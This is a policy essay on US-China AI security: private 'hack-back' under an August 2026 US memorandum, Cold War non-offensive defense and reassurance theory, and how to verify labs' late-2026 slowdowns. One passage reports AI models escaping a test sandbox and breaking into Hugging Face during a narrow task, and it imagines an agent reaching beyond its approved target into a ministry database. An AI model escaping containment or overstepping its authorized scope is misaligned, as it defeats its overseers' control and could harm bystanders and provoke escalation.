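China's rules may backfire in a similar way. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg concluded that they could force ambitious specialists to choose early between staying in China and leaving for good. A student who expects to lose the right to travel after joining DeepSeek has a reason to take a first job abroad. Founders may also register their companies overseas before they have anything worth protecting. The approval rules keep current experts in the country but risk losing some future ones.

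### What informal contact carries

Researchers learn from one another much that published papers leave out, such as which training runs failed, which safety tests a model had learned to pass without being safe, and which results nobody could repeat. In *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), Li, an analyst at a Singapore university, describes the loss of this exchange: "What stops moving is the tacit layer." Li expects elite researchers and founders to keep crossing borders while students and mid-career engineers move less. The figures on students fit that prediction, but China's approval rules apply to the elite first.

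Each country also learns something about the other's intentions through contact between researchers. An American who talks regularly with people at a Chinese lab can learn whether they think AGI is close, whether they have enough chips, and whether colleagues have moved to projects they can't discuss. Silence can cause alarm. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. An analyst who noticed Chinese researchers disappearing from conferences in 2026 might draw a similar conclusion, although the Manus sale would be enough to explain their absence.

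Scientists helped to correct such misreadings during the Cold War. In 1964, at one of the Pugwash conferences for scientists from both sides, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defenses would feed the arms race, three years before McNamara put the argument to a baffled Kosygin. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista credits these exchanges with helping to change Soviet thinking before the ABM Treaty of 1972. Officials might have brought about that change on their own, but the scientists had started earlier and could discuss the idea without committing their governments to it.

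Conversations of that kind are harder when a researcher needs permission to attend and must report on everyone they met. The reports carry information back to Beijing, but the American researcher will guess that they exist and say less. Scientists may also know little about what their leaders want, and they can pass on a falsehood in good faith. After anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet doctors told the American biologist Matthew Meselson that tainted meat was to blame, and he found their account plausible. In 1992 Russia let Meselson's team visit the city. The team mapped where the victims had been and found a narrow band downwind of a military laboratory, indicating that the anthrax had come from there.

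## Active cyber defense by AI companies

When researchers from rival countries meet less often, their governments depend more on spies and hackers to learn what the other side is doing. Some of this hacking is defensive. Active cyber defense goes beyond guarding one's own network, and in its strongest forms the defender enters the attacker's computers. In August 2026 Trump ordered a program under which private American companies will break into foreign computers for the government. His memorandum does not mention AI labs, but its wording could cover operations against people who steal from them.

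### From decoys to hack-back

| Measure | What the company does | Whose computers it touches | May it act alone under US law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Plants fake files or machines that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them | Its own | Generally yes |
| Account bans | Cuts off suspected attackers or distillers | Its own | Yes |
| Court-ordered takedown | Asks a judge, or helps the government ask one, to seize web addresses or servers | Those within the court's reach | No, it needs the order |
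| Covert surveillance | Enters the attacker's system to look around | The attacker's | No |
| Hack-back | Deletes files or disables the system | The attacker's | No |

A lab could leave a file that looks like model weights on a quiet part of its network, where no employee has reason to open it, so that opening it would expose an intruder. In *License to Hack*, the law firm Crowell & Moring advises companies to audit such decoys, because a file that sends information back from a thief's machine carries more legal risk than one that stays on the company's network.

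Account bans work only on attackers who use the company's own service. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a China-linked group had used Claude for espionage with little human input. Anthropic could close the group's accounts, but it could not have cut the group off from a downloaded model. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) cites a Taiwanese security firm that saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after turning to DeepSeek and other open models.

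Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit dismantles hackers' infrastructure by legal means, and Google recently set up a similar team. In late August 2026, the Justice Department and the FBI seized the web domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter, with a court's permission. Uren (2026), writing in a security newsletter, explains that the hackers had written the domain names into their software, so losing them disabled the tools. He still expects Beijing to keep using such networks because they are so useful.

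The main federal limit on active cyber defense is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030. It makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to send code that intentionally causes damage, as Cooper and Chertoff (2026) explain in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*. The act has no exception for victims, so a lab that broke into a thief's server to delete its own stolen weights would be breaking the same law as the thief.

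### Buchanan's cybersecurity dilemma

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, the political scientist Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, applied the ideas of Herz and Jervis to hacking. He argues that some governments break into foreign networks to protect themselves, contrary to the common assumption that they do so only to attack or steal.

Before launching a cyberattack, a state has to find a way in, learn how the network is arranged and place software where it will be useful, so it must break in early if it wants the option of attacking later. A state that only wants to defend itself also gains from breaking in early, because it can study a rival's tools and see which targets the rival has chosen. Both states break in the same way, and software that copies files can often be used to destroy them.

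Buchanan told Defense One that in the 2000s the United States hacked Chinese hackers to learn who they were and how they worked, then used the information to improve its own defenses. If the Chinese had found the intrusion, they would have had little reason to see it as defensive.

Officials who discover an intruder have to guess what the intruder meant to do next. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cybersecurity Dilemma*, their guess is likely to depend on how much they trust the other country, how important the network is, and how threatening they think intrusions are in general. These factors are all separate from the intrusion itself, and all three would count against an American company found inside a Chinese military contractor's network.

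Active cyber defense is the part of lab security most likely to look like an attack, because it involves intruding on a rival's computers, which most people would call an attack. Encryption and guards avoid this problem because they don't intrude on a rival's computers.

### The memorandum of August 12, 2026

The legal basis for private hacking is now the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It tells the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security to run a joint program against foreign criminal groups. The main terms are:

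- **Who may take part.** Private American companies, large or small, that pass government vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments.
- **Surveillance operations.** The company secretly enters a system without its owner's permission to collect information, including information for later attacks.
- **Effects operations.** The company manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems, data, or physical equipment that computers control.
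- **Approval.** Each department names a director for the program. The directors must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before the company acts.
- **Bond.** The departments may require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it loses if it breaks the contract.
- **Upper limit.** The directors may not approve an operation likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law.

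Cooper and Chertoff point out that the upper limit bars the two directors from approving such operations but does not specify whether someone more senior could.

The hacking law also explains why the memorandum insists on federal control. Section 1030(f) exempts lawfully authorized activity of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The exemption might also cover a company that acts only for the government and under its supervision, but no court has decided whether it does. The program is therefore much closer to defense contracting than to hack-back by victims, and Cooper and Chertoff expect the participants to be mostly defense contractors and small specialist hacking firms. A victim would more likely supply information, which the memorandum allows it to do through a commercial agreement with a participant.

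The definition of a target matters most for relations with other states. A foreign group qualifies if it commits cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests, unless it is "an institutional part" of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under such a government's direction. Officials must assume that a group has no such connection unless "clear intelligence" establishes one. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption is a response to states that use criminals as proxies, because the link between a state and its proxies is hard to prove.

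The presidential memo's wording does not forbid action against every state-associated group, although CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* interprets it that way. A contractor that works mostly for a ministry but also sells to criminals is arguably not "wholly operated" by the state, so it could be a lawful target even if American intelligence knew about its ties to the ministry. Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher (2026), in *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, also consider the definition broad enough to include criminal groups that a state supports. The State Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are supposed to have a chance to object before an operation, under rules in a classified annex.

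The departments had until October 11 to write operating procedures. Four days after the deadline, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still arranging the program's leadership and had not decided how to pay or protect the companies. As of early December, there was no public sign of the procedures or of an AI developer joining the program.

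An AI developer could contribute without joining, because a participating company could use the developer's model to do the hacking. Bearman notes that nothing in the memorandum excludes operations by AI agents. Some labs already work with the security agencies. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make their technology available on classified systems. News reports in June suggested that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations.

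### A stolen model on a contractor's server

Suppose an intruder copies an American lab's weights to a server in China. The server belongs to a contractor that hacks for both criminals and the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service.

In March 2025 the Justice Department charged employees of one such contractor, i-Soon, which it called an "ostensibly private" company, with hacking at the direction of two Chinese ministries. According to Security Affairs' *U.S. Department of Justice (DoJ) charges 12 Chinese nationals*, the hackers sold stolen data to the Chinese government or to third parties. The group behind QScan and QTRouter worked for a company in Nanjing whose customers included the Chinese army and the intelligence ministry from the i-Soon case.

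| What happens | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| The lab traces the weights to the server. | The server is only a relay, and its real owner is an innocent business. |
| An approved company proposes to delete the copy. | It wants the work and overstates its evidence. |
| Federal officials decide that the contractor is a permitted target. | They don't know about the ministry, or they know and rely on the word "wholly". |
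| The directors approve the operation in writing. | They hurry, because the thief may be making more copies. |
| The company's staff or AI agents enter the server and wipe it. | They also reach machines that hold the ministry's files. |
| The ministry discovers the intrusion. | It sees an American attack on Chinese intelligence. |
| Beijing answers. | It retaliates against the lab, the company or an unrelated network. |

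Finding the right machine is hard because hackers route their traffic through other people's equipment. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Nanjing group built a relay network from thousands of infected internet-connected devices around the world and commercial servers it had leased. An operation against the last visible address could damage a clinic's router without affecting the stolen file.

A worse problem is that a thief can copy a large model within hours, whereas CSIS estimates that determining whether a group is criminal or state-backed could take months. If the directors wait for a reliable answer, the operation will probably accomplish nothing, because the thief will have made other copies by then. If they act within hours, they will have to rely on the presumption that the contractor is not state-run when they know least about it.

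AI agents could act within those hours, but they might not stop where they should. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including a prototype meant only for internal use. While trying to complete a narrow test task, the models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tried to contain them and had not told them to attack anyone. Agents told to attack a real target would have more permission and weaker barriers. The agent wiping the contractor's server might find a password there for a ministry database and treat the database as part of the job.

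The memorandum requires a company that finds it has exceeded its approved limits to stop and notify the government immediately, which helps only if somebody notices in time. Cooper and Chertoff add that an agent that bypasses its limits is by definition outside government supervision, so the company could lose its legal protection. The public text does not require anyone to tell the foreign government that the damage was an accident.

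Once the ministry finds the intrusion, the program's legal design makes it harder for Washington to reassure Beijing. To bring companies under the exemption in section 1030(f), the memorandum declares that they act exclusively on the government's behalf. That protects them in an American court, but it also makes every operation an official act of the United States. Washington couldn't plausibly tell Beijing that a private firm had gone too far on its own.

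Retaliation might start before an operation is over. According to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*, when the FBI took control of a network of hijacked routers that a Chinese government contractor had managed, someone tried to stop it by attacking the FBI's systems, but failed. A small company might not be able to defend itself as well. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* also warns that foreign states working with criminals could step up their campaigns against the companies that take part.

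Beijing could also do nothing. The ministry would have lost a stolen file and some of a contractor's equipment, and complaining in public would mean admitting that it employed the thief.

### Whether the benefits justify the risk

CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the best short case for using private companies. Cybercrime costs the United States more than $20 billion a year by some estimates, and the government has too few people to pursue every group. Large technology companies run much of the infrastructure that criminals use, and some have intelligence on hackers comparable to a state's. They could act faster than the government and against more targets at once. Hackers would also have to spend time and money replacing each server or domain they lost.

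A lab would bring something of its own, because it can recognize its model even when a thief has renamed the files.

But the case for active defense is stronger against fraud and ransomware than against the theft of model weights. Shutting down a ransomware gang's servers stops its crimes for a while because it needs them every day, whereas a thief who has copied a model offline no longer needs the server. Hacking could help a lab more by revealing a theft before it happened, but the lab would have to enter a rival's network early and stay hidden, which Buchanan considered the hardest activity to distinguish from preparing an attack.

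Distillation might be a more practical target, since distillers rely on resellers and relay networks that have to keep running. The memorandum does not define "cyber-enabled crime", so officials could try to include the use of fraudulent accounts. A program against gangs could then be used against the suppliers of Chinese AI companies. Lawsuits and domain seizures would disrupt some of the same networks with far less risk of confusion.

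Companies have their own reasons to hesitate. *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* (Bailey, 2026) doubts that executives of firms large enough to matter will accept such ill-defined legal and operational risks. The memorandum does not protect companies from foreign hacking laws, lawsuits by bystanders or the loss of their insurance. CSIS reports that companies also fear for their employees, particularly if the government directs the companies to target drug cartels. An AI lab with staff and customers around the world has more to lose than a small firm whose only client is the Pentagon.

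CSIS recommends starting with a pilot program, such as one to seize criminals' cryptocurrency, and giving companies a list of approved targets. A list would be especially useful in the contractor scenario, because officials could investigate a group's ties to a state before there was an urgent need to act. Bearman proposes testing AI agents on realistic simulated networks, monitoring them live, having a way to shut them down, keeping tamper-proof logs, and allowing a narrower set of targets when AI carries out the operation.

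### China's response

Chinese officials and state media readily object to American hacking, though they have not objected to American labs encrypting their weights. In March 2026, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about talks between the Pentagon and AI companies on automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. She replied that Washington was asking technology companies to serve its military and political targets, and that China had raised its "deep concern" through several channels (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

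Global Times' *US cyberattack push risks fueling ‘privateer-style’ cyber piracy* (2026), published two days after the August memorandum, quoted Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy. He called the program a plan to issue "cyber privateering licenses", a reference to the private ships that governments once authorized to attack their enemies. Xiao predicted that American contractors would pose as non-state actors while attacking countries around the world. He rejected American reports that China uses contract hackers in the same way, although the i-Soon charges describe such an arrangement in detail.

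The ministry was nearly as harsh about a much milder step, the seizure of the QScan and QTRouter domains. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 27, 2026* (2026), Lin called the accusations baseless and said others had condemned the United States as a "hacking empire". He accused the NSA of placing attack tools in China's National Time Service Center to prepare for large-scale sabotage. The tone therefore does not show whether Beijing considers a court order less threatening than a break-in. Lin's example is more informative because Buchanan's defender would also want that kind of hidden access.

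### How often cyber operations escalate

Researchers have mostly found little escalation in cyber conflict. Valeriano and Jensen (2019), in *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, examined cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Few of the attacks sought a decisive effect, and attacks did not generally lead to counterattacks. They still argued for restraint, because they thought a more aggressive American policy could cause escalation and would not make the operations more effective.

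*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, by Erica and Shawn Lonergan, explains why cyber operations tend not to escalate. A state that acts in secret doesn't publicly challenge its rival to respond. Cyber operations are also technically difficult and usually do limited damage, and a state that retaliates may have to give up access it would rather use for spying. The Lonergans think escalation becomes more plausible when an operation seems to threaten a country's ability to fight.

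*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jervis and Jason Healey, argues that whether cyber operations lead to escalation depends on the situation. In quiet times, a cyber operation can ease tension because it lets a government respond without using its army. In an acute crisis, the same kind of operation can set off a fight.

In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham considered whether China or the United States might use force in a crisis after finding an intruder whose access would allow a major attack. They acknowledged that other scholars had found little evidence that such discoveries lead to force. Claims that hacking can calm a crisis should also be treated cautiously. The research described in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* relies largely on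 theory because there have been few crises to study.

Judging by the historical record, the worst version of the contractor scenario is unlikely in any single case, but the risk adds up across a large program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one operation in a thousand leads to a serious dispute and that the operations are independent. Fifty operations a year would carry about a 5 percent chance of at least one such dispute, and a thousand, which AI agents might make affordable, about a 63 percent chance. The record also comes mainly from states that chose their targets slowly and had their own reasons for restraint, whereas a company paid for each operation would have a reason to propose more.

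A deadly accident would be harder to contain. Harding (2025) and other CSIS researchers ran three wargames in which American policymakers had to respond to a cyberattack that killed people at home, and found dangerous confusion about how to do so. Chinese officials might be just as confused if an American operation shut down a hospital, especially during a standoff over Taiwan. The public text of the August memorandum does not require companies to suspend their operations in such a crisis, although the classified annex may.

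## Making lab security visibly defensive

Rivals have more reason to fear hacking back than any other kind of lab protection, so a country that wants its security to look harmless could start by forgoing it. In the 1970s and 1980s, West European peace researchers explored a similar approach for entire armies. They wanted forces that could defend their own territory but were visibly unable to invade anyone else's, an idea now known as non-offensive defense.

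### Armies that cannot invade

The West German researcher Horst Afheldt published an early and influential plan for defending West Germany in 1976. He reasoned from nuclear strategy that an army tempts its enemy to strike first if it threatens to attack, or if it bunches its forces where one blow could destroy them. He therefore proposed spreading small infantry units with anti-tank weapons across the whole country. They could wear down an invader anywhere and offered no large target to bomb, but they could not have mounted an invasion themselves.

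The Danish researcher Anders Boserup and the Cambridge economist Robert Neild helped to turn such plans into a general theory. Bjørn Møller, another Danish scholar, coined the term "non-offensive defense". The usual aim of arms control was a balance of forces, but these writers wanted each side's defense (D) to be stronger than the other side's offense (O):

D(A) > O(B) and D(B) > O(A)

If two states can each attack with a strength of 6 but defend with only 5, either could win by attacking, even though their forces are equal. If each cuts its offense to 3 and raises its defense to 7, neither could win that way. Møller thought states could usually make this change without becoming weaker, because a prepared defender needs only about a third of the attacker's strength to hold a position. Analysts dispute how far that rule of thumb extends beyond single battles, and it fails against a surprise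 attack.

| Forces to keep | Forces to give up or reduce |
|---|---|
| Dispersed infantry with anti-tank weapons | Large tank formations near the border |
| Barriers and fortifications | Equipment for crossing rivers under fire |
| Air defenses that protect home territory | Air defenses that travel with an advancing army |
| Supplies stored around the country | Transport for a long campaign abroad |

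Some designs kept a number of tanks but made them depend on a fixed network of depots and infantry. The tanks would move quickly inside that network and badly outside it, like a spider on and off its web.

Critics replied that a defense needs counterattacks. An army that only waits lets the enemy choose when and where to fight, and it can't recover lost ground. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in the early 1980s that NATO should go further and threaten to counterattack into Eastern Europe. Møller answered that defenders could counterattack as far as their own border and stop there. He accepted the old complaint that hardly any weapon is purely defensive, and said observers should judge whole forces and war plans instead. But a country needs mobile troops to cover a large territory or to keep a promise to help its allies, and those troops could overrun a small neighbor.

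### Gorbachev's cuts and the 1990 treaty

Mikhail Gorbachev gave these ideas their main test. In a speech to the United Nations on December 7, 1988, he promised that the Soviet Union would do the following within about two years, without waiting for the West to do anything in return:

- cut its armed forces by 500,000 people, about a tenth of the total
- withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them
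- remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft from Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union
- bring home assault-landing and river-crossing units.

The river-crossing units were few, but an army needs them to advance across Germany and has much less use for them when defending its own territory.

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe followed in November 1990. It limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact each to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armored vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, and it let each side inspect the other. It did not cover navies or nuclear weapons. Negotiators had set out to remove each side's ability to launch a surprise attack or a large offensive, which was close to what Afheldt and his successors had wanted.

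Western officials disagreed about how much Gorbachev's announcement proved. NATO counted about 51,500 Warsaw Pact tanks in Europe and about 16,400 of its own, so the pact would still have had two and a half times as many after the promised cuts. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, said the Cold War was not over, and he suspected Gorbachev of trying to divide the Western alliance. The administration then spent months reviewing its policy.

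The political scientist Andrew Kydd credits several Soviet steps with changing Western minds. One was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991, according to Brookings (2016). More than two-thirds of them were Soviet. Others were the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the cuts of 1988 and, above all, Gorbachev's decision not to use force when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989.

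The case therefore provides encouraging evidence about large concessions but less evidence about defensive design. The Warsaw Pact was already falling apart when the 1990 treaty was signed, so nobody can separate the effect of fewer tanks from that of the alliance's collapse. The Soviet army also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains before the treaty's limits applied, which revived some of the suspicion eased by the cuts.

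### When a gesture is convincing

In Kydd's theory of reassurance, a gesture is persuasive if a security seeker would be willing to make it and an expansionist state wouldn't. Both lose if a rival exploits their restraint, but only the expansionist state also gives up a chance it wanted to exploit the rival.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out Kydd's model as a game with two rounds. Two states choose whether to cooperate on a smaller matter, see what the other did, and then choose again on a larger one. These are the payoffs in the second round:

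| Outcome for a state | Security seeker | Expansionist state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits the other | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by *s*, the size of the first step. Let *t* be trust, the probability each state gives to the other being a security seeker. If security seekers cooperate in the first round and expansionists don't, each state's first move reveals its type. An expansionist could pretend to be a security seeker to exploit the other later. It would gain 2*t* on average in the second round but lose *s* in the first, so it does better not to pretend if *s* is above 2*t*. When *t* is under one half, a security seeker gains from risking cooperation in the first round if *s* is below 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

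| Trust, *t* | Smallest first step an expansionist would not fake | Largest first step a security seeker would risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 1.50 |

A convincing first step therefore exists at every level of trust, and Kydd concluded that security seekers can always find a way to reassure each other. But at 10 percent trust, the step has to be worth between 20 and 25 percent of what comes later, and no government can measure the stakes that precisely.

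Yoder and Haynes tested the model on volunteers, mostly undergraduates, who played it for money. Steps of intermediate size worked best, as Kydd predicted, but much less well than he expected. At the most favorable size, pairs of security seekers cooperated in the second round only a little over 40 percent of the time. When trust was low, 60 to 80 percent of such pairs ended in conflict even with intermediate steps. Many players responded to slight doubts by assuming the worst.

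Governments have more time and expertise than students, so they may interpret signals better, but the signals they receive are also far messier. In *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on Cold War signaling, Bowen (2021) points out that policymakers face large amounts of conflicting information and that states have reasons to manipulate what they reveal.

### A defensive posture for a lab

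Rendall and colleagues apply part of this thinking to AI. They suggest that a country could signal cooperative intentions by sharing its methods for keeping AI under control. They cite the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Neither superpower wanted the other to lose control of its arsenal. Similarly, a country would not benefit if its rival lost control of a superintelligence.

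Others want to develop technology that favors defense, such as tools that detect new viruses sooner. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Vitalik Buterin's "defensive acceleration" as the best-known version of this idea and cites similar language from Anthropic and OpenAI. These proposals concern what labs build, whereas non-offensive defense would also apply to how a country guards the labs.

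The posture below is an inference from this literature and from Kydd's theory. None of the authors above proposed it.

| Part | What it costs | What it would prove |
|---|---|---|
| Protect weights and methods strongly | Money and slower research | Almost nothing about intent, since expansionists would do it too |
| Keep protection apart from military projects | Lost contracts, duplicated staff and less help from the NSA | Something, if outsiders can see separate staff, budgets and machines |
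| Publish capability and safety results | Rivals learn what is possible | That known models are roughly as capable as the lab claims, if someone can check |
| Stay out of foreign networks | Less warning of thefts | Little, because nobody can prove an absence, though one discovered break-in would disprove it |
| Give notice of major steps | Rivals get time to prepare or interfere | More each time a notice turns out to be accurate |
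| Allow some outside checking | Delay and a risk of leaks | The most, depending on who the checkers are and what they may see |

Strong security does little to prove that a lab's intentions are defensive, but it makes the other parts of a defensive posture easier to adopt. A poorly protected lab has good reason to hide how capable its models are, because publishing the results would tell thieves what to steal. Better security lets it publish them at less risk. Security should also stay constant. Writers on non-offensive defense worried that if an army had pulled its tanks back from a border, returning them during a crisis would look like preparation for an attack. A lab that relaxed its security in calm periods and tightened it when tension rose would cause the same alarm.

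Separating protection from military work would probably do the most to change how other countries see lab security. A civilian agency could pass on the NSA's warnings and vet the lab's staff, while the armed forces bought their models under separate contracts and ran them on separate machines. Trump's June 2026 memorandum instead covers both kinds of work. Even with separation, the armed forces could copy a model from the civilian side within hours, so an inspection could confirm the separation only for the day it took place. Tying the weights to chips in named civilian data centers would make copying harder, but it would conflict with the memorandum's requirement that no vendor be able to disable a system on which American forces depend.

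Labs could announce the date, approximate size and purpose of their largest training runs, much as governments gave notice of military exercises during the Cold War. In an agreement signed in Stockholm in 1986, European and North American governments promised 42 days' warning of any land exercise involving at least 13,000 troops, and they accepted inspections at short notice. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomes American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Officials could also use the hotline to give notice of planned actions.

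If the aim is for each side's defense to beat the other's offense, Chinese labs should also be hard for Americans to steal from. Washington could help by publishing its security methods, as it did with permissive action links. But American spies would then find it harder to learn whether China had started the kind of project that Americans fear.

### The pacing steps of November 2026

Two American companies took or proposed steps toward restraint at the end of 2026. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had argued that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. On November 30 he announced several measures, which Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes:

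- Anthropic postponed the main training run for its next models, which had been due to start in November, until January. The delay is at least six weeks.
- After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on better ones.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
- It is moving more than 100 people to alignment, security and safeguards work, including some of its most senior capabilities leads.

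The same day, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Progress past each threshold would require proof of sufficient safeguards. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a yardstick, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for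 GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Under the proposal, labs would agree not to go below a certain loss until their monitoring of AI behavior reached a concrete milestone.

Kydd's test is whether a country bent on dominance would have taken the same step. Such a country might well have accepted Anthropic's delay, because Amodei said the time would go largely into better security for the model's weights, and a company building a weapon would also want to improve its security before finishing it. Moving senior researchers away from capabilities work is more persuasive, because it gives up capabilities progress for as long as they are away.

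The six-week delay did give up some of the American lead. Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei first called for a slowdown. A limit that holds every company to the same pace would also preserve the leader's advantage. A Chinese reader would notice that Amodei wants to coordinate with Beijing on safety while keeping the export controls on chips, and that he writes "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

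Companies can't speak for the American government, either. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Nothing Anthropic or OpenAI has announced would stop Washington from pressing the companies to speed up again.

### What a foreign government could verify

| Step | What outsiders can see | What could be happening instead |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Power use at data centers, at best | The same chips are improving an existing model |
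| 14-day wait | Nothing | Researchers use the model from the first day |
| Paused releases | No new products | The company keeps better models for itself or the state |
| Staff moves | Some job titles and publications | New hires replace the people who moved |
| Limit on loss | A number the company publishes | The company chose a flattering test |

Americans can't easily check the delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished one stage of training and moved its computers to the next. Another commenter answered that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Chinese intelligence is unlikely to rely on that, though it may reassure some people in San Francisco.

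The pause in releases could backfire abroad. Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to prevent misuse, as a cautious company should when its filters are weak. But outsiders can't tell whether a model is being withheld from everyone or saved for the company's government.

OpenAI's yardstick has a different problem. The Rupture Brief reports that each lab measures its loss on its own private code, and that neither OpenAI essay names an outside verifier. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 that the companies' numbers are not comparable. He also showed that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Later training that rewards good answers had improved o1, and a government that watched only loss would have missed the improvement.

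A neutral body could write a common test and run it on each lab's models to make the results comparable. Labs could also deposit sealed records of their training plans so that nobody could rewrite them later. These proposals include neither measure, and neither would reveal whether a lab was keeping another model secret.

The central difficulty in making security look defensive is that keeping outsiders from seeing into a lab reassures its owner but worries a rival. Publishing results helps only if the rival believes them, which still requires someone to look inside.

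Arms inspectors have found partial ways to verify compliance while limiting what they see of a site's secrets. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors outside a Soviet factory could X-ray part of a missile's canister to tell a permitted type from a banned one, without seeing the full design. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a company cover sensitive equipment during a visit. An inspector at an AI lab could similarly query a model through a locked terminal and read records of how much computing power was used to train it, without access to the weights.

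The closest current proposal is Amodei's embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. A Chinese official would still have little reason to trust an evaluator that an American company had invited and could send home. Evaluators from a country that both governments trusted would be more convincing, but either government might suspect them of spying.

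The comparison with missiles also weakens over time. Inspectors could count launchers, and a new missile needed a large factory. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring needed to enforce a limit on superintelligence. They also expect better algorithms to eventually let developers build it on widely available hardware. Checking the largest data centers could therefore give some reassurance for a few years, but it would not show what else a country was building.

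### Whether restraint looks like weakness

A deterrence theorist would object that advocates of these measures misjudge China's leaders. If those leaders are expansionist, they may conclude from a delayed training run that American companies have lost their nerve or fear their own public. They would use the six weeks to catch up. Every published test result would also show them how far they had to go.

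This objection has a good answer for most of the posture, because non-offensive defense gives up the means of attack but keeps the means of protection. A lab that guards its weights closely, leaves foreign networks alone and publicly discloses how capable its models are gives an expansionist state nothing to steal. Glaser recommended this kind of policy for a government that does not know what kind of rival it faces.

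The reply is weaker for the pacing steps, which do give a rival time. In Kydd's model, the risk of being exploited can't be removed, because an expansionist could just as easily make a gesture that nobody could exploit. A government can only keep the risk small enough to survive. Some advocates of non-offensive defense recommended that a state take limited steps without conditions, invite the other side to respond, and promise to go further if it does. If the other side doesn't respond, the state stops, having lost little.

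Gorbachev went much further, and by the end of 1991 the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union had dissolved. The withdrawal of six tank divisions was not the main cause, but Chinese leaders have long studied the Soviet collapse as a warning, and they may draw a harsher lesson about unilateral restraint than Western scholars do. They would have less to fear from a step with a fixed end. Anthropic's delay has one for now, although Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the company's security and alignment work is not good enough by January.
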